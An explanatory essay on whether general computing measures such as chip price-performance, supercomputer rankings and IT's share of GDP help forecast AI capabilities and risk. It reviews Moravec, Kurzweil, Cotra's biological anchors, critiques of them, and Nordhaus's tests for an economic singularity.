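# Do general measures of computing progress help to forecast AI progress and AI risk?

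## Two kinds of indicator, and what it means for one to carry information

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have long used measures of computing in general, such as the price of a calculation, the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of the largest supercomputers and the information-technology (IT) sector's share of the economy. These seemed a natural guide because AI runs on computers, which for decades got cheaper and faster at a fairly regular pace. Researchers now also collect data on AI itself, which raises the question of whether the older, broader measures still help to forecast what AI systems will be able to do or how much harm they might cause.

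A general IT indicator measures computing, or the IT sector, as a whole. The most familiar one is price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Transistor counts, the quantity in Moore's law, are the number of tiny switches on a chip. The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers every June and November. Their combined performance is measured in FLOP per second on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark in which a machine solves a very large system of linear equations. IT's share of GDP measures the sector in money. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* cites a question from the forecasting site Metaculus about what percentage of US GDP software and information services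 will contribute at the end of 2030.

An AI-specific indicator measures AI systems or what goes into them. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Benchmark scores record how many problems in a fixed set a model solves, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Developers' revenue is what customers pay them for AI. Chip sales measure an earlier input. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a dataset of the number of AI chips that the main designers and manufacturers ship, and the computing capacity of those chips.

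The border between the two kinds is blurry. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks the price-performance of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, but it includes only GPUs that developers used to train models with over a billion parameters or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. A Metaculus question about GPUs used a graphics-benchmark score per dollar, which is closer to what video-game players care about. Sempere points out that both the operations and the dollars in "FLOP per dollar" are ambiguous. Some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, and chips run much faster on 8-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones. He also imagines a company like the AI start-up Inflection raising a billion dollars from Nvidia and Microsoft and handing it back to them for chips and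 data centres, which would make it unclear what the chips cost.

### From cheaper computing to risk

The argument for watching general indicators is that cheaper computing lets developers use more training compute, which makes models more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Other factors also affect each of these steps.

The compute in a training run is roughly the FLOP a dollar buys times the dollars the developer spends, so if price-performance doubles but the budget halves, the compute stays the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. It also finds, in a data insight of October 2026, that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two periods do not quite match, but dividing one rate by the other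 suggests that spending on the chips grew by something like two-thirds a year, faster than price-performance.

Not all of that hardware is used to train models, either. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI splits the largest developers' compute into research, training and inference (running finished models for users), and it argues elsewhere that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Total computing could therefore grow rapidly while the largest training run stays the same size.

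Capability depends on algorithms, data and people as well as training compute. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it can improve with no change in hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year for frontier models, because of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. This is the price of running models, not of training them. Still, if chips improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, most of the fall must have come from something other than chips.

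Miles Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, made an early attempt to say exactly how hardware progress becomes AI progress. He described four routes:

- Faster hardware raises the level of performance that a given algorithm can reach, because researchers can train larger neural networks on larger data sets in a reasonable time.
- Software that splits a job across many machines lets developers put more hardware to work at once. A large cluster is worth little to a program that can only run on one processor.
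- Faster hardware lets a system do the same task equally well in less time. A more efficient algorithm on the old hardware has the same effect.
- Cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

Credit for progress is hard to divide between hardware and algorithms, because better hardware lets researchers run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Brundage cites a 2013 estimate by Katja Grace that, across several domains, algorithmic progress had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware progress. If researchers found some of those algorithms only because they had enough computing power to try many bad ones, hardware deserves part of the algorithmic share. Software likewise deserves some credit for the results of large clusters, which look like a gain from hardware alone.

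Brundage also wanted a model of AI progress to include people, both as researchers, whom he suggests counting in "quality-adjusted research years", and as a hidden contribution to results. A program that reaches a score without hand-tuning represents more progress than one that a graduate student had to tune, but the score alone doesn't show the difference. He adds the supply of training data, which varies by task. He calls these mechanisms a set of building blocks and did not fit an equation to data. His paper therefore gives good reasons to think that hardware is a cause of AI progress, but no new estimate of how large a cause.

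Risk also depends on deployment and safeguards, so it is not obvious whether greater capability raises or lowers it. A model kept on an isolated machine can do less harm than a weaker one with access to a million people's email. Capable models may also prompt stricter testing, tighter access and new laws. Sempere notes that a high estimate of risk can lead people to take measures that reduce the risk, which complicates forecasting. He also notes that "existential risk" can mean human extinction or the loss of a large part of humanity's potential, so two forecasters may give different numbers without disagreeing.

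Inferring the probability of a catastrophe from the price of a GPU requires all of these steps. A general indicator could be a good guide to training compute but useless for forecasting risk.

### Cause, correlation and added information

People who say that computing progress "matters" for AI may mean any of three claims. The first is that it causes AI progress, so AI would have advanced less if computing had stayed expensive. The second is that the two move together. The third, which is the one a forecaster should care about, is that learning the latest figure for computing would improve a forecast of AI. None of the three implies the others. For example, Sempere's list of very noisy proxies for AI progress includes mentions in political speeches. Nobody thinks that speeches make models better, but a count of these mentions might conceivably give a forecaster information about AI that they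 had missed.

The reverse case, in which a large cause carries no new information, is more important here. Suppose that a model scores 100 on some index today, and that every doubling of training compute adds 5 points. Everyone knows that price-performance will double twice in the next four years, as it always has, which will add 10 points. Spending is uncertain: it is equally likely to stay flat or to double four times, which would add another 20 points. The final score will be either 110 or 130, so the best single forecast is 120, which will be off by 10 points in either case.

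If the forecaster learned in advance that price-performance would double twice in the next four years, the forecast would stay at 120 and still miss by 10. Hardware accounts for half of the expected rise, but the forecast already assumed those doublings. Learning future spending instead would eliminate the miss.

Hardware is a useful indicator only when its progress is uncertain. In the second version of the example, price-performance doubles either once or three times, again with equal probability and independently of spending. Its expected contribution is still 10 points, but measuring it now improves the forecast. The table gives the typical forecast error (the root mean square, in points) for both versions.

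| What the forecaster learns in advance | Hardware growth certain | Hardware growth uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 11.2 |
| Price-performance | 10 | 10 |
| Spending | 0 | 5 |

Added information is the improvement in a forecast from learning an indicator's value, given everything the forecaster already knows. With squared error as the yardstick, and writing *Y* for the outcome, *X* for the indicator and *K* for what the forecaster knows beforehand, it comes to

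Var(*Y* | *K*) − E[Var(*Y* | *K*, *X*)],

the variance that remains before the reading minus the variance that the forecaster can expect to remain after it. In the uncertain version of the example this is 125 − 100 = 25 for price-performance and 125 − 25 = 100 for spending. The *K* matters a great deal. Somebody who had never heard of Moore's law would learn plenty from a chart of chip prices, and a professional forecaster might learn nothing from the same chart.

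Econometricians have a narrower version of the same idea. In 1969, Clive Granger proposed testing whether the past values of one series improve forecasts of another. A positive result is called "Granger causality", but it shows only that the first series helps to predict the second, not that the first causes the second.

### Why growing series correlate with everything

Charts of AI performance against computing power usually show a close fit, but the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. If two quantities grow exponentially, *x* at rate *g* and *y* at rate *h*, their logarithms are straight lines in time: ln *x* = *a* + *gt* and ln *y* = *b* + *ht*. Eliminating *t* makes ln *y* an exact linear function of ln *x*, with slope *h*/*g*. The correlation between the logarithms is therefore 1, whatever the two quantities are. For example, the balance of a savings account at fixed interest would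 fit training compute just as well as chip prices do.

Statisticians have known about this for a century. Udny Yule's paper *Why do we sometimes get Nonsense Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) found a correlation of 0.9512 between the death rate and the share of English marriages performed by the Church of England, for the years 1866 to 1911. Yule thought the correlation was nonsense, though he remarked that one could, "given a little ingenuity and goodwill", explain it, for instance by saying that the progress of science had reduced both. When Spanos (2016), in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, subtracted a curved trend from each series and removed the dependence of each year on the two years before, the correlation fell to 0.003.

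Unrelated series can correlate even without steady growth. *No evidence for an association between gender equality and pathogen prevalence* (2022) compared a measure of gender inequality with series generated from coin flips, where each value was the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. More than 77% of these series correlated with gender inequality at the 1% significance level, which a valid test would reach by chance only once in a hundred tries. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) finds that distance correlation, a statistic that also detects curved relationships, likewise produces spurious correlations between unrelated series that wander randomly.

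This is why departures from trend are the better test. If cheaper computing drives AI progress from year to year, AI should run ahead of its trend after computing does, and lag when computing lags. A savings account balance, which also grows steadily, would fail this test. Computing does depart from its trend. Epoch AI reports that the price-performance of AI chips improved by an average of 49% a year, but it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over.

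The test has limits. It requires choosing a trend, and a wrong choice can produce a spurious result again. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) cites a proof that, when trends break partway, adding a trend term does not prevent a spurious result. Annual data over a few decades also contain few real departures from the trend. And the test cannot detect a cause that never leaves its trend, like the certain hardware growth in the example, so a null result does not mean that hardware is unimportant.

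In an odd departure from the usual pattern, the supercomputer rankings grew more slowly in the second half of 2026 because AI was expanding. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put the combined speed of the list at 18.73 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP per second) in June, up from 14.99 six months earlier. By November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the total had risen only another 4.4%, to 19.57, and TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware attributes the slowdown to hardware going into AI data centres, most of which never enter the ranking. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) adds that AI companies' purchases have made memory and other components hard for anyone else to get.

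Half a year of data is weak evidence, but it suggests that a general indicator can now weaken because AI is doing well. It also makes it harder to treat hardware as an independent variable, as Brundage proposes, since AI demand now partly determines who gets the hardware.

### What seven cases can show

Researchers can score forecasts of AI capability once the outcomes are known. They can't wait to see whether humans go extinct, so they have to ask forecasters what evidence they think would be informative. Value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to shift their probability for another, counting shifts in both directions. If a forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe would stay at 5% however the TOP500 turned out, the TOP500 question has a VOI of zero for them. VOI describes what forecasters believe about evidence, and those beliefs may be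 wrong.

Seven cases provide different kinds of evidence about how useful general indicators are. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil assumed the causal link when they used the price of computing to predict when human-level AI would arrive, so their work provides predicted dates to compare with events. The economist William Nordhaus tested whether economic statistics showed signs of an approaching singularity, which is evidence about the economy more than about what AI can do. Douglas and Verstyuk fitted a long-run relation between computing capital and AI output, and the common-trend problem is most serious in their case. The record of chips, training compute and capabilities since 2010 is evidence about causes and their relative size.

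The other three cases concern forecasters. The Metaculus AI progress tournament of 2020 to 2023 provides forecast errors on both general and AI-specific questions. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast both compute and catastrophe. Comparing these forecasts shows how the two sets of beliefs relate, but does not test whether the catastrophe forecasts are accurate. Work on the value of information (VOI) for AI extinction risk records which answers forecasters say would change their minds.

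## Dating human-level AI from the price of computing

The oldest way to forecast AI progress from a general IT indicator is to estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs, then extend the price trend of computing to predict the year when a computer that fast will be cheap. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this several times between the 1970s and the 1990s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought the method to a much larger audience.

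Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because biologists understand its wiring fairly well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. He reached a figure for the whole brain as follows:

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
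3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

According to Moravec, a personal computer with 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in 1990. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same money takes log2(10^8), or about 26.6, doublings. Computer performance had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, and at that pace a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing power 40 years after 1990, in 2030. Moravec thought that the doubling time had since shrunk to 12 months, which would give 2017, and he settled on "before 2030".

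An error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast date only in proportion to the logarithm of the error. If the brain needs *k* times more computation than the forecaster thought, and the doubling time is *T*, the date moves later by *T* × log2 *k*. An underestimate by a factor of 1,000 therefore delays the date by almost exactly ten doubling times.

| Doubling time | Brain needs 10^11 per second | Moravec's estimate, 10^14 | Brain needs 10^17 per second |
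|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2007 | 2017 | 2027 |
| 18 months | 2015 | 2030 | 2045 |
| 24 months | 2023 | 2043 | 2063 |

The right-hand column is plausible. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the same method with an upper limit of 10^17 operations per second, which he thought was enough to simulate every neuron individually. The doubling time matters at least as much, since lengthening it from 12 to 24 months makes the date in the middle column 26 years later.

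Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 while working at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support for the estimate, because he could have found a tenth or a hundredth just as plausible.

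### The price of computing and the computers that AI got

Moravec did not think that AI simply follows the general price trend. By his account, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Falling prices put cheaper machines in more research groups rather than giving AI programs more power. A 1 MIPS machine was a $100,000 Vax in the early 1980s and a $10,000 workstation by the middle of the decade. The power available to AI programs started to double every year only after 1990.

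He told this story to explain why AI had disappointed for so long and why it would now speed up. But it also counts against the price of computing as an indicator, because for thirty years the price did not predict how much computing AI programs used.

Moravec's predicted dates also changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in 1974 he had put the brain at 10^12 operations per second. He had thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years, but nobody funded one. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still wrote that a millionfold gap between computers and brains could close within a decade.

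In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina according to the number of neurons. The result was 10^13 operations per second, equal to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, the machine he used for comparison in *The Universal Robot*. He wrote that if prices kept falling, a $10 million supercomputer would have that power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. A decade later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold. The date for the personal computer stayed at about 2030, but this doesn't confirm the original forecast, because the higher estimate happened to be offset by newer data showing that prices were falling faster.

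Kurzweil assumed faster growth in computing per dollar than Moravec did, and his estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much in about twenty years. Computerwoche printed a list of his predicted dates, in which $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in 2020 and the computing power of a thousand brains in 2030, when machine intelligence matches human intelligence.

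Kurzweil then predicted a "Singularity" for 2045, when technical progress would become too fast for unaided humans to follow. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from his 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend $10^12 a year on computing. That would pay for a billion $1,000 machines with a combined 10^26 calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10^26, so one year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

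Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 13 years requires price-performance to double about every five months. A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil* (2004) quotes an earlier set of his dates, in which $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049. Those dates imply a slower doubling, about every nine months.

Even if the hardware arrived on time, someone would still have to write the software. Kurzweil acknowledged that this was the more controversial part. He argued that engineers would learn the methods from the brain as scientists came to understand it.

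### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, redid the calculation in a 2020 draft report. She asked when a developer could afford to *train* a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a mind, but training a modern AI model is a separate and very large expense.

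Nobody knows how much training such a model needs, so she divided her probability among six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI summarises the anchors and their weights. All the amounts are based on the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
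| Short horizon | Brain-sized neural network, feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Same network, feedback after 10^3 to 10^6 seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Same network, feedback after 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

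The horizon is roughly how many seconds of human-speed experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to all six anchors being too low.

She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later supplied alternative inputs for the model.

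If algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every 2.5 years, these trends add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, so the effective compute a developer can afford grows about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware prices contribute less than a third of the doublings. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the training requirement would move the forecast date of human-level AI by 25 years if falling hardware prices were the only trend, but by less than eight years with all three trends.

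Cotra combined the two sides and got a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Two years later she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Most of her reasons had little to do with the price of computing. She now thought that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. That is easier than automating science as a whole, so it makes smaller models and shorter horizons more plausible. She gave explicit weight to the idea that scaling up language models might be enough on its own. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more research money, and noted that models had kept improving as they grew larger.

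Cotra's only hardware correction was to the amount of computation a dollar bought in 2020, which she had underestimated by a factor of almost ten. She left the growth rate unchanged. At 1.3 doublings a year, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, so the correction can account for perhaps a quarter of the move from 2050 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's inputs with later data. It draws on John Crox's 2025 report card on a successor model by Tom Davidson. Cotra's estimates of spending and FLOP per dollar were close, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and it roughly tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Using the measured rates moves the Davidson model's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI)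 from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate than the study found because a narrow benchmark is easier to optimise than a transformative task. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Cotra forecast the general IT indicator well, but her date for human-level AI may still be off by decades. We can't yet be sure, because human-level AI hasn't arrived and the retrospective can only compare her median date with what forecasters expect now.

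### Whether anyone can know the requirement

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach. He argued that nobody knows how to calculate when AI will arrive from an amount of computation. The brain is one design that works with one amount of computation, and researchers can't find out how much a different design would need until they have that design. He added that averaging six guesses doesn't help if none of them is connected to the answer.

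Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. He argued that if current methods would not produce human-level AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

His essay is an imaginary dialogue that opens with Moravec in 1988 predicting strong AI for about 2010. Some readers called this unfair because *Mind Children* predicted human-level computing power in a $10 million supercomputer by 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030. The disagreement shows how easily people can repeat a hardware forecast as an AI forecast.

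Later events partly support Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten observes that the new paradigm he expected has not appeared, and that the effect of better methods has been measurable as a multiplier on compute, much as Cotra assumed. But most forecasters have moved towards earlier dates, as he said they should. His complaint about the brain estimates also looks strong, since Moravec's 1988 figure was 10^13 operations per second and a 2023 paper discussed below uses 10^20 to 10^21.

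 At the pace of AI chips since 2023, a doubling every 21 months, the gap between those figures is worth 40 years or more.

Faster growth narrows the range of dates implied by uncertainty about how much computation human-level AI needs. Cotra's anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, a range that takes 33 years to cross at 2.5-fold growth a year and under 13 years at 10.7-fold. But most of the faster growth comes from algorithms and spending, which chip prices do not measure.

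The blogger Nostalgebraist made a related complaint that Cotra's model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law continues. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, a developer can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. He also said in passing that her forecast for algorithms had very little support, which turned out to be the more important criticism.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, defended using the numbers to bound the date of transformative AI rather than pinpoint it. He agreed that developers probably won't build it in one brute-force training run, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. But on Cotra's trends, developers could by 2060 afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing, and they would have had four decades to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all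 animals in history have performed. He therefore gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

These bounds are loose, since a 50% chance by 2060 leaves a 50% chance of a later date or none. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra saw reasons to treat the single training run as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by using it as a central estimate.

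Yudkowsky's dialogue poses a dilemma for this kind of defence. If better methods reliably arrive before 2050, that date is predictably too late, and a forecaster should choose an earlier one. If ignorance makes the first AI need much more computing than a brain, 2050 isn't a safe upper bound either. Karnofsky's version works best as a reply to people who think that AI this century is absurd, because plentiful computing removes one reason for thinking so.

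### From slow chips to late AI

Other forecasters have argued that human-level AI will come late because chips are improving too slowly. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten conditions, give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiply these to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

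Chips matter most for the condition that an AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run per human equivalent, which they think is 16% likely. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second and that hardware in 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain. Because they see no real successor to the transistor, they expect cost efficiency to improve by at most about two orders of magnitude within 15 years. That would leave a gap of three orders of magnitude, so an AGI would have to use only a thousandth of the brain's computation. They think there is an 80% chance that the computation an AGI needs is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. A normal distribution with that spread on a log scale puts about 17% of the probability below one thousandth, close to their 16%.

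A gain of two orders of magnitude in 15 years is 36% a year. AI chips have improved faster so far, by 49% a year according to Epoch AI. If that pace lasted for 15 years, hardware would gain 2.6 orders of magnitude, and the same normal curve would give 22% instead of 17%. The hardware premise therefore looks somewhat too pessimistic, but correcting it only raises the final answer from 0.4% to about 0.5%.

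*The Price of Progress* reports that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, it would fall 125- to 1,000-fold in three years, as much as or more than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for hardware in fifteen. Their wide range for software already covered some of this, and reaching a benchmark score is much less than doing a job. Astral Codex Ten reports that models can now do many tasks that take people hours and are approaching tasks that take a day. None of this meets the definition of transformative AGI, but it suggests that chip prices are a poor guide to what a given level of AI performance will cost.

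Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 46% probability to another condition, that manufacturers massively expand the production of chips and power. Setting both of these conditions to 100% would raise the result only to about 5%, because it also depends on the probabilities for robots, regulation, war and the other conditions. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a small number, but reply that they conditioned each one properly. Their conclusion depends more on whether they did so than on the future of the transistor.

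### Predictions that events have settled

Most of the predictions that have come due are about hardware.

| Prediction | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 operations per second in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Correct, and early |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 | 2020 | Wrong by a factor of about 1,000 |
| Cotra, 2020: growth in FLOP per dollar | 2020 to 2025 | About right |
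| Cotra, 2020: growth in algorithmic efficiency | 2020 to 2025 | Much too slow |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 instructions per second in a home computer | Before 2030 | Open, but close |
| Kurzweil: AI that matches human abilities | 2029 or 2030 | Open |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: no transformative AGI | 2043 | Open |

Cotra's corrected estimate is that a dollar bought nearly 10^18 FLOP in 2020. At that price, $1,000 bought about 10^21 FLOP, or about 10^13 FLOP per second from a machine in constant use for three years. Kurzweil's figure for 2020, 10^16 per second, was therefore about a thousand times too high. Moravec's home computer needs only ten times the 2020 level, which $1,000 would buy in 2028 if prices halve every 2.5 years, or in 2026 if computing per dollar grows by 49% a year. These are rough figures, since an instruction is not quite a FLOP and data-centre chips are not home computers,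 but Moravec's hardware date looks about right. At the same rates, $1,000 would not buy Kurzweil's 10^16 until some time between 2037 and 2045.

The supercomputer prediction is the most instructive. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. By the standard of his 1988 book, a brain's worth of computing has been on sale for over twenty years. Human-level AI did not follow, so anyone who expected it as soon as the hardware was available was wrong. Moravec's reply is that nobody used such machines for robotics, but this means that a forecaster needs to know several things besides the price of computing.

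The forecasts of AI itself are still unresolved. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which will be fairly easy to judge. Transformative AGI before 2043 would count heavily against the forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave it one chance in 250. Cotra's forecasts are harder to score because she spread her probability over most of a century, and a single arrival date would fit almost any distribution that wide.

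## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Kurzweil predicted a Singularity in 2045. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American economic statistics. He revised the paper in 2017 and published the final version in 2021. Most of the data in the 2017 revision end between 2012 and 2015, years before ChatGPT's release.

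Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" to mean that progress in IT and AI crosses some boundary, after which economic growth rises steeply and keeps rising. He dates the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. But he argues that this need not affect growth in the economy as a whole. People also consume goods such as food, and factories need labour, energy and materials as well as information. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other goods and inputs.

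### Why substitution decides the question

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the use of one input rises relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Suppose information gets 10% cheaper every year compared with everything else. If σ is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more of it each year relative to other inputs, so relative spending on it grows by about 2.5%. If σ is 0.75, they use only about 7.5% more, and relative spending on it shrinks by about 2.5%. Whenever σ is below one, information takes up a smaller share of the economy as it gets cheaper.

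Nordhaus first looked at consumer spending. If consumers shift their spending towards goods that are rapidly getting cheaper, growth in total consumption can approach but not exceed the growth rate of the fastest-improving sector, so such a shift would not lead to a singularity. He also found no such shift. Across up to 90 categories of American consumption since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little share of spending, and changing shares lowered growth by about 0.1% a year.

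Production is different because machines can help to make more machines. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, information capital *K* and labour, which stands for everything else. If *A* is the productivity of capital, *n* the growth rate of labour and α capital's share of income, output grows at the rate

g(*Y*) = α[g(*A*) + g(*K*)] + (1 − α)*n*.

When capital improves quickly, the outcome depends on σ:

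- If σ is below one, α shrinks towards zero and growth falls to *n*. Better computers eventually make no difference.
- If σ is exactly one, α stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate.
- If σ is above one, α approaches 100% and growth rises without limit.

The unlimited growth comes from a feedback loop. Once α is close to 100%, output is nearly proportional to *AK*. If *A* grows at a constant rate *h*, output per unit of capital grows at about that rate too. People invest a fixed fraction of output in new capital, so the capital stock grows faster each year, and output growth speeds up too.

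Nordhaus simulated this with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and a σ of 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages rise by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income approaches zero.

### Six tests on American data

The model predicts how several published series should behave as a singularity approaches. Nordhaus checked five of them, then added a test for errors in the productivity statistics.

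| Series | Expected near a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948 to 2014, depending on the method | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | 1.0% a year in 2000 to 2014, far below its 1950s peak | None |
| Capital's share of income | Approaching 100% | Rising by up to 0.47 points a year since 2000 | About 2100 |
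| Capital stock relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling by 0.2% a year in 2000 to 2012 | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Approaching 100% | 4.6% in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | Over a century away |
| Productivity growth outside the IT industries | Rising, if statisticians undercount IT's improvement | No general acceleration between 1987 and 2014 | None |

The elasticity is the most important number in the model and the hardest to estimate. Nordhaus's basic regression gives 1.08, but adding a time trend lowers it to 0.66. The trend allows for the possibility that technology has steadily favoured one input for reasons unrelated to prices, which can't be distinguished from easy substitution using the data. He concludes that the data provide little, if any, evidence on this question. For information-processing equipment, he calculated an elasticity of 1.57 between 1929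 and 2015, but 0.71 after 2000.

Nordhaus measured productivity by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century to the 1950s and has been much slower since 1970. A recent rise would have been weak evidence for a singularity because it could have had many causes, but the absence of one is stronger evidence that no acceleration had begun.

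The total capital stock grew slightly more slowly than output throughout 1960–2012. The stock of computers grew faster than output, by 21.1% a year in the 1990s and 6.3% a year after 2000, but it was too small a part of the total stock to change the total.

Information capital includes information-processing equipment and intellectual property such as software and research. Its share of all private capital grew by about 1.5% a year between 1960 and 2012. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2150. However, equipment's share of all capital fell after 1990, from 4.5% to 3.7%. Two related measures, IT's share of GDP and its share of the stock market, later became forecasting questions on Metaculus.

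Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that productivity was exploding but that the statistics missed it. Nordhaus replied that most undercounting in one industry would show up as productivity growth in others. For instance, if statisticians underestimate how much airlines' computers have improved, they will credit the extra output to the airlines' own productivity. He therefore looked for acceleration in industries that use IT and found no general pattern. The computer and electronics industry stood out, with productivity growth averaging 7.6% a year, but its growth slowed from 11.0% before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

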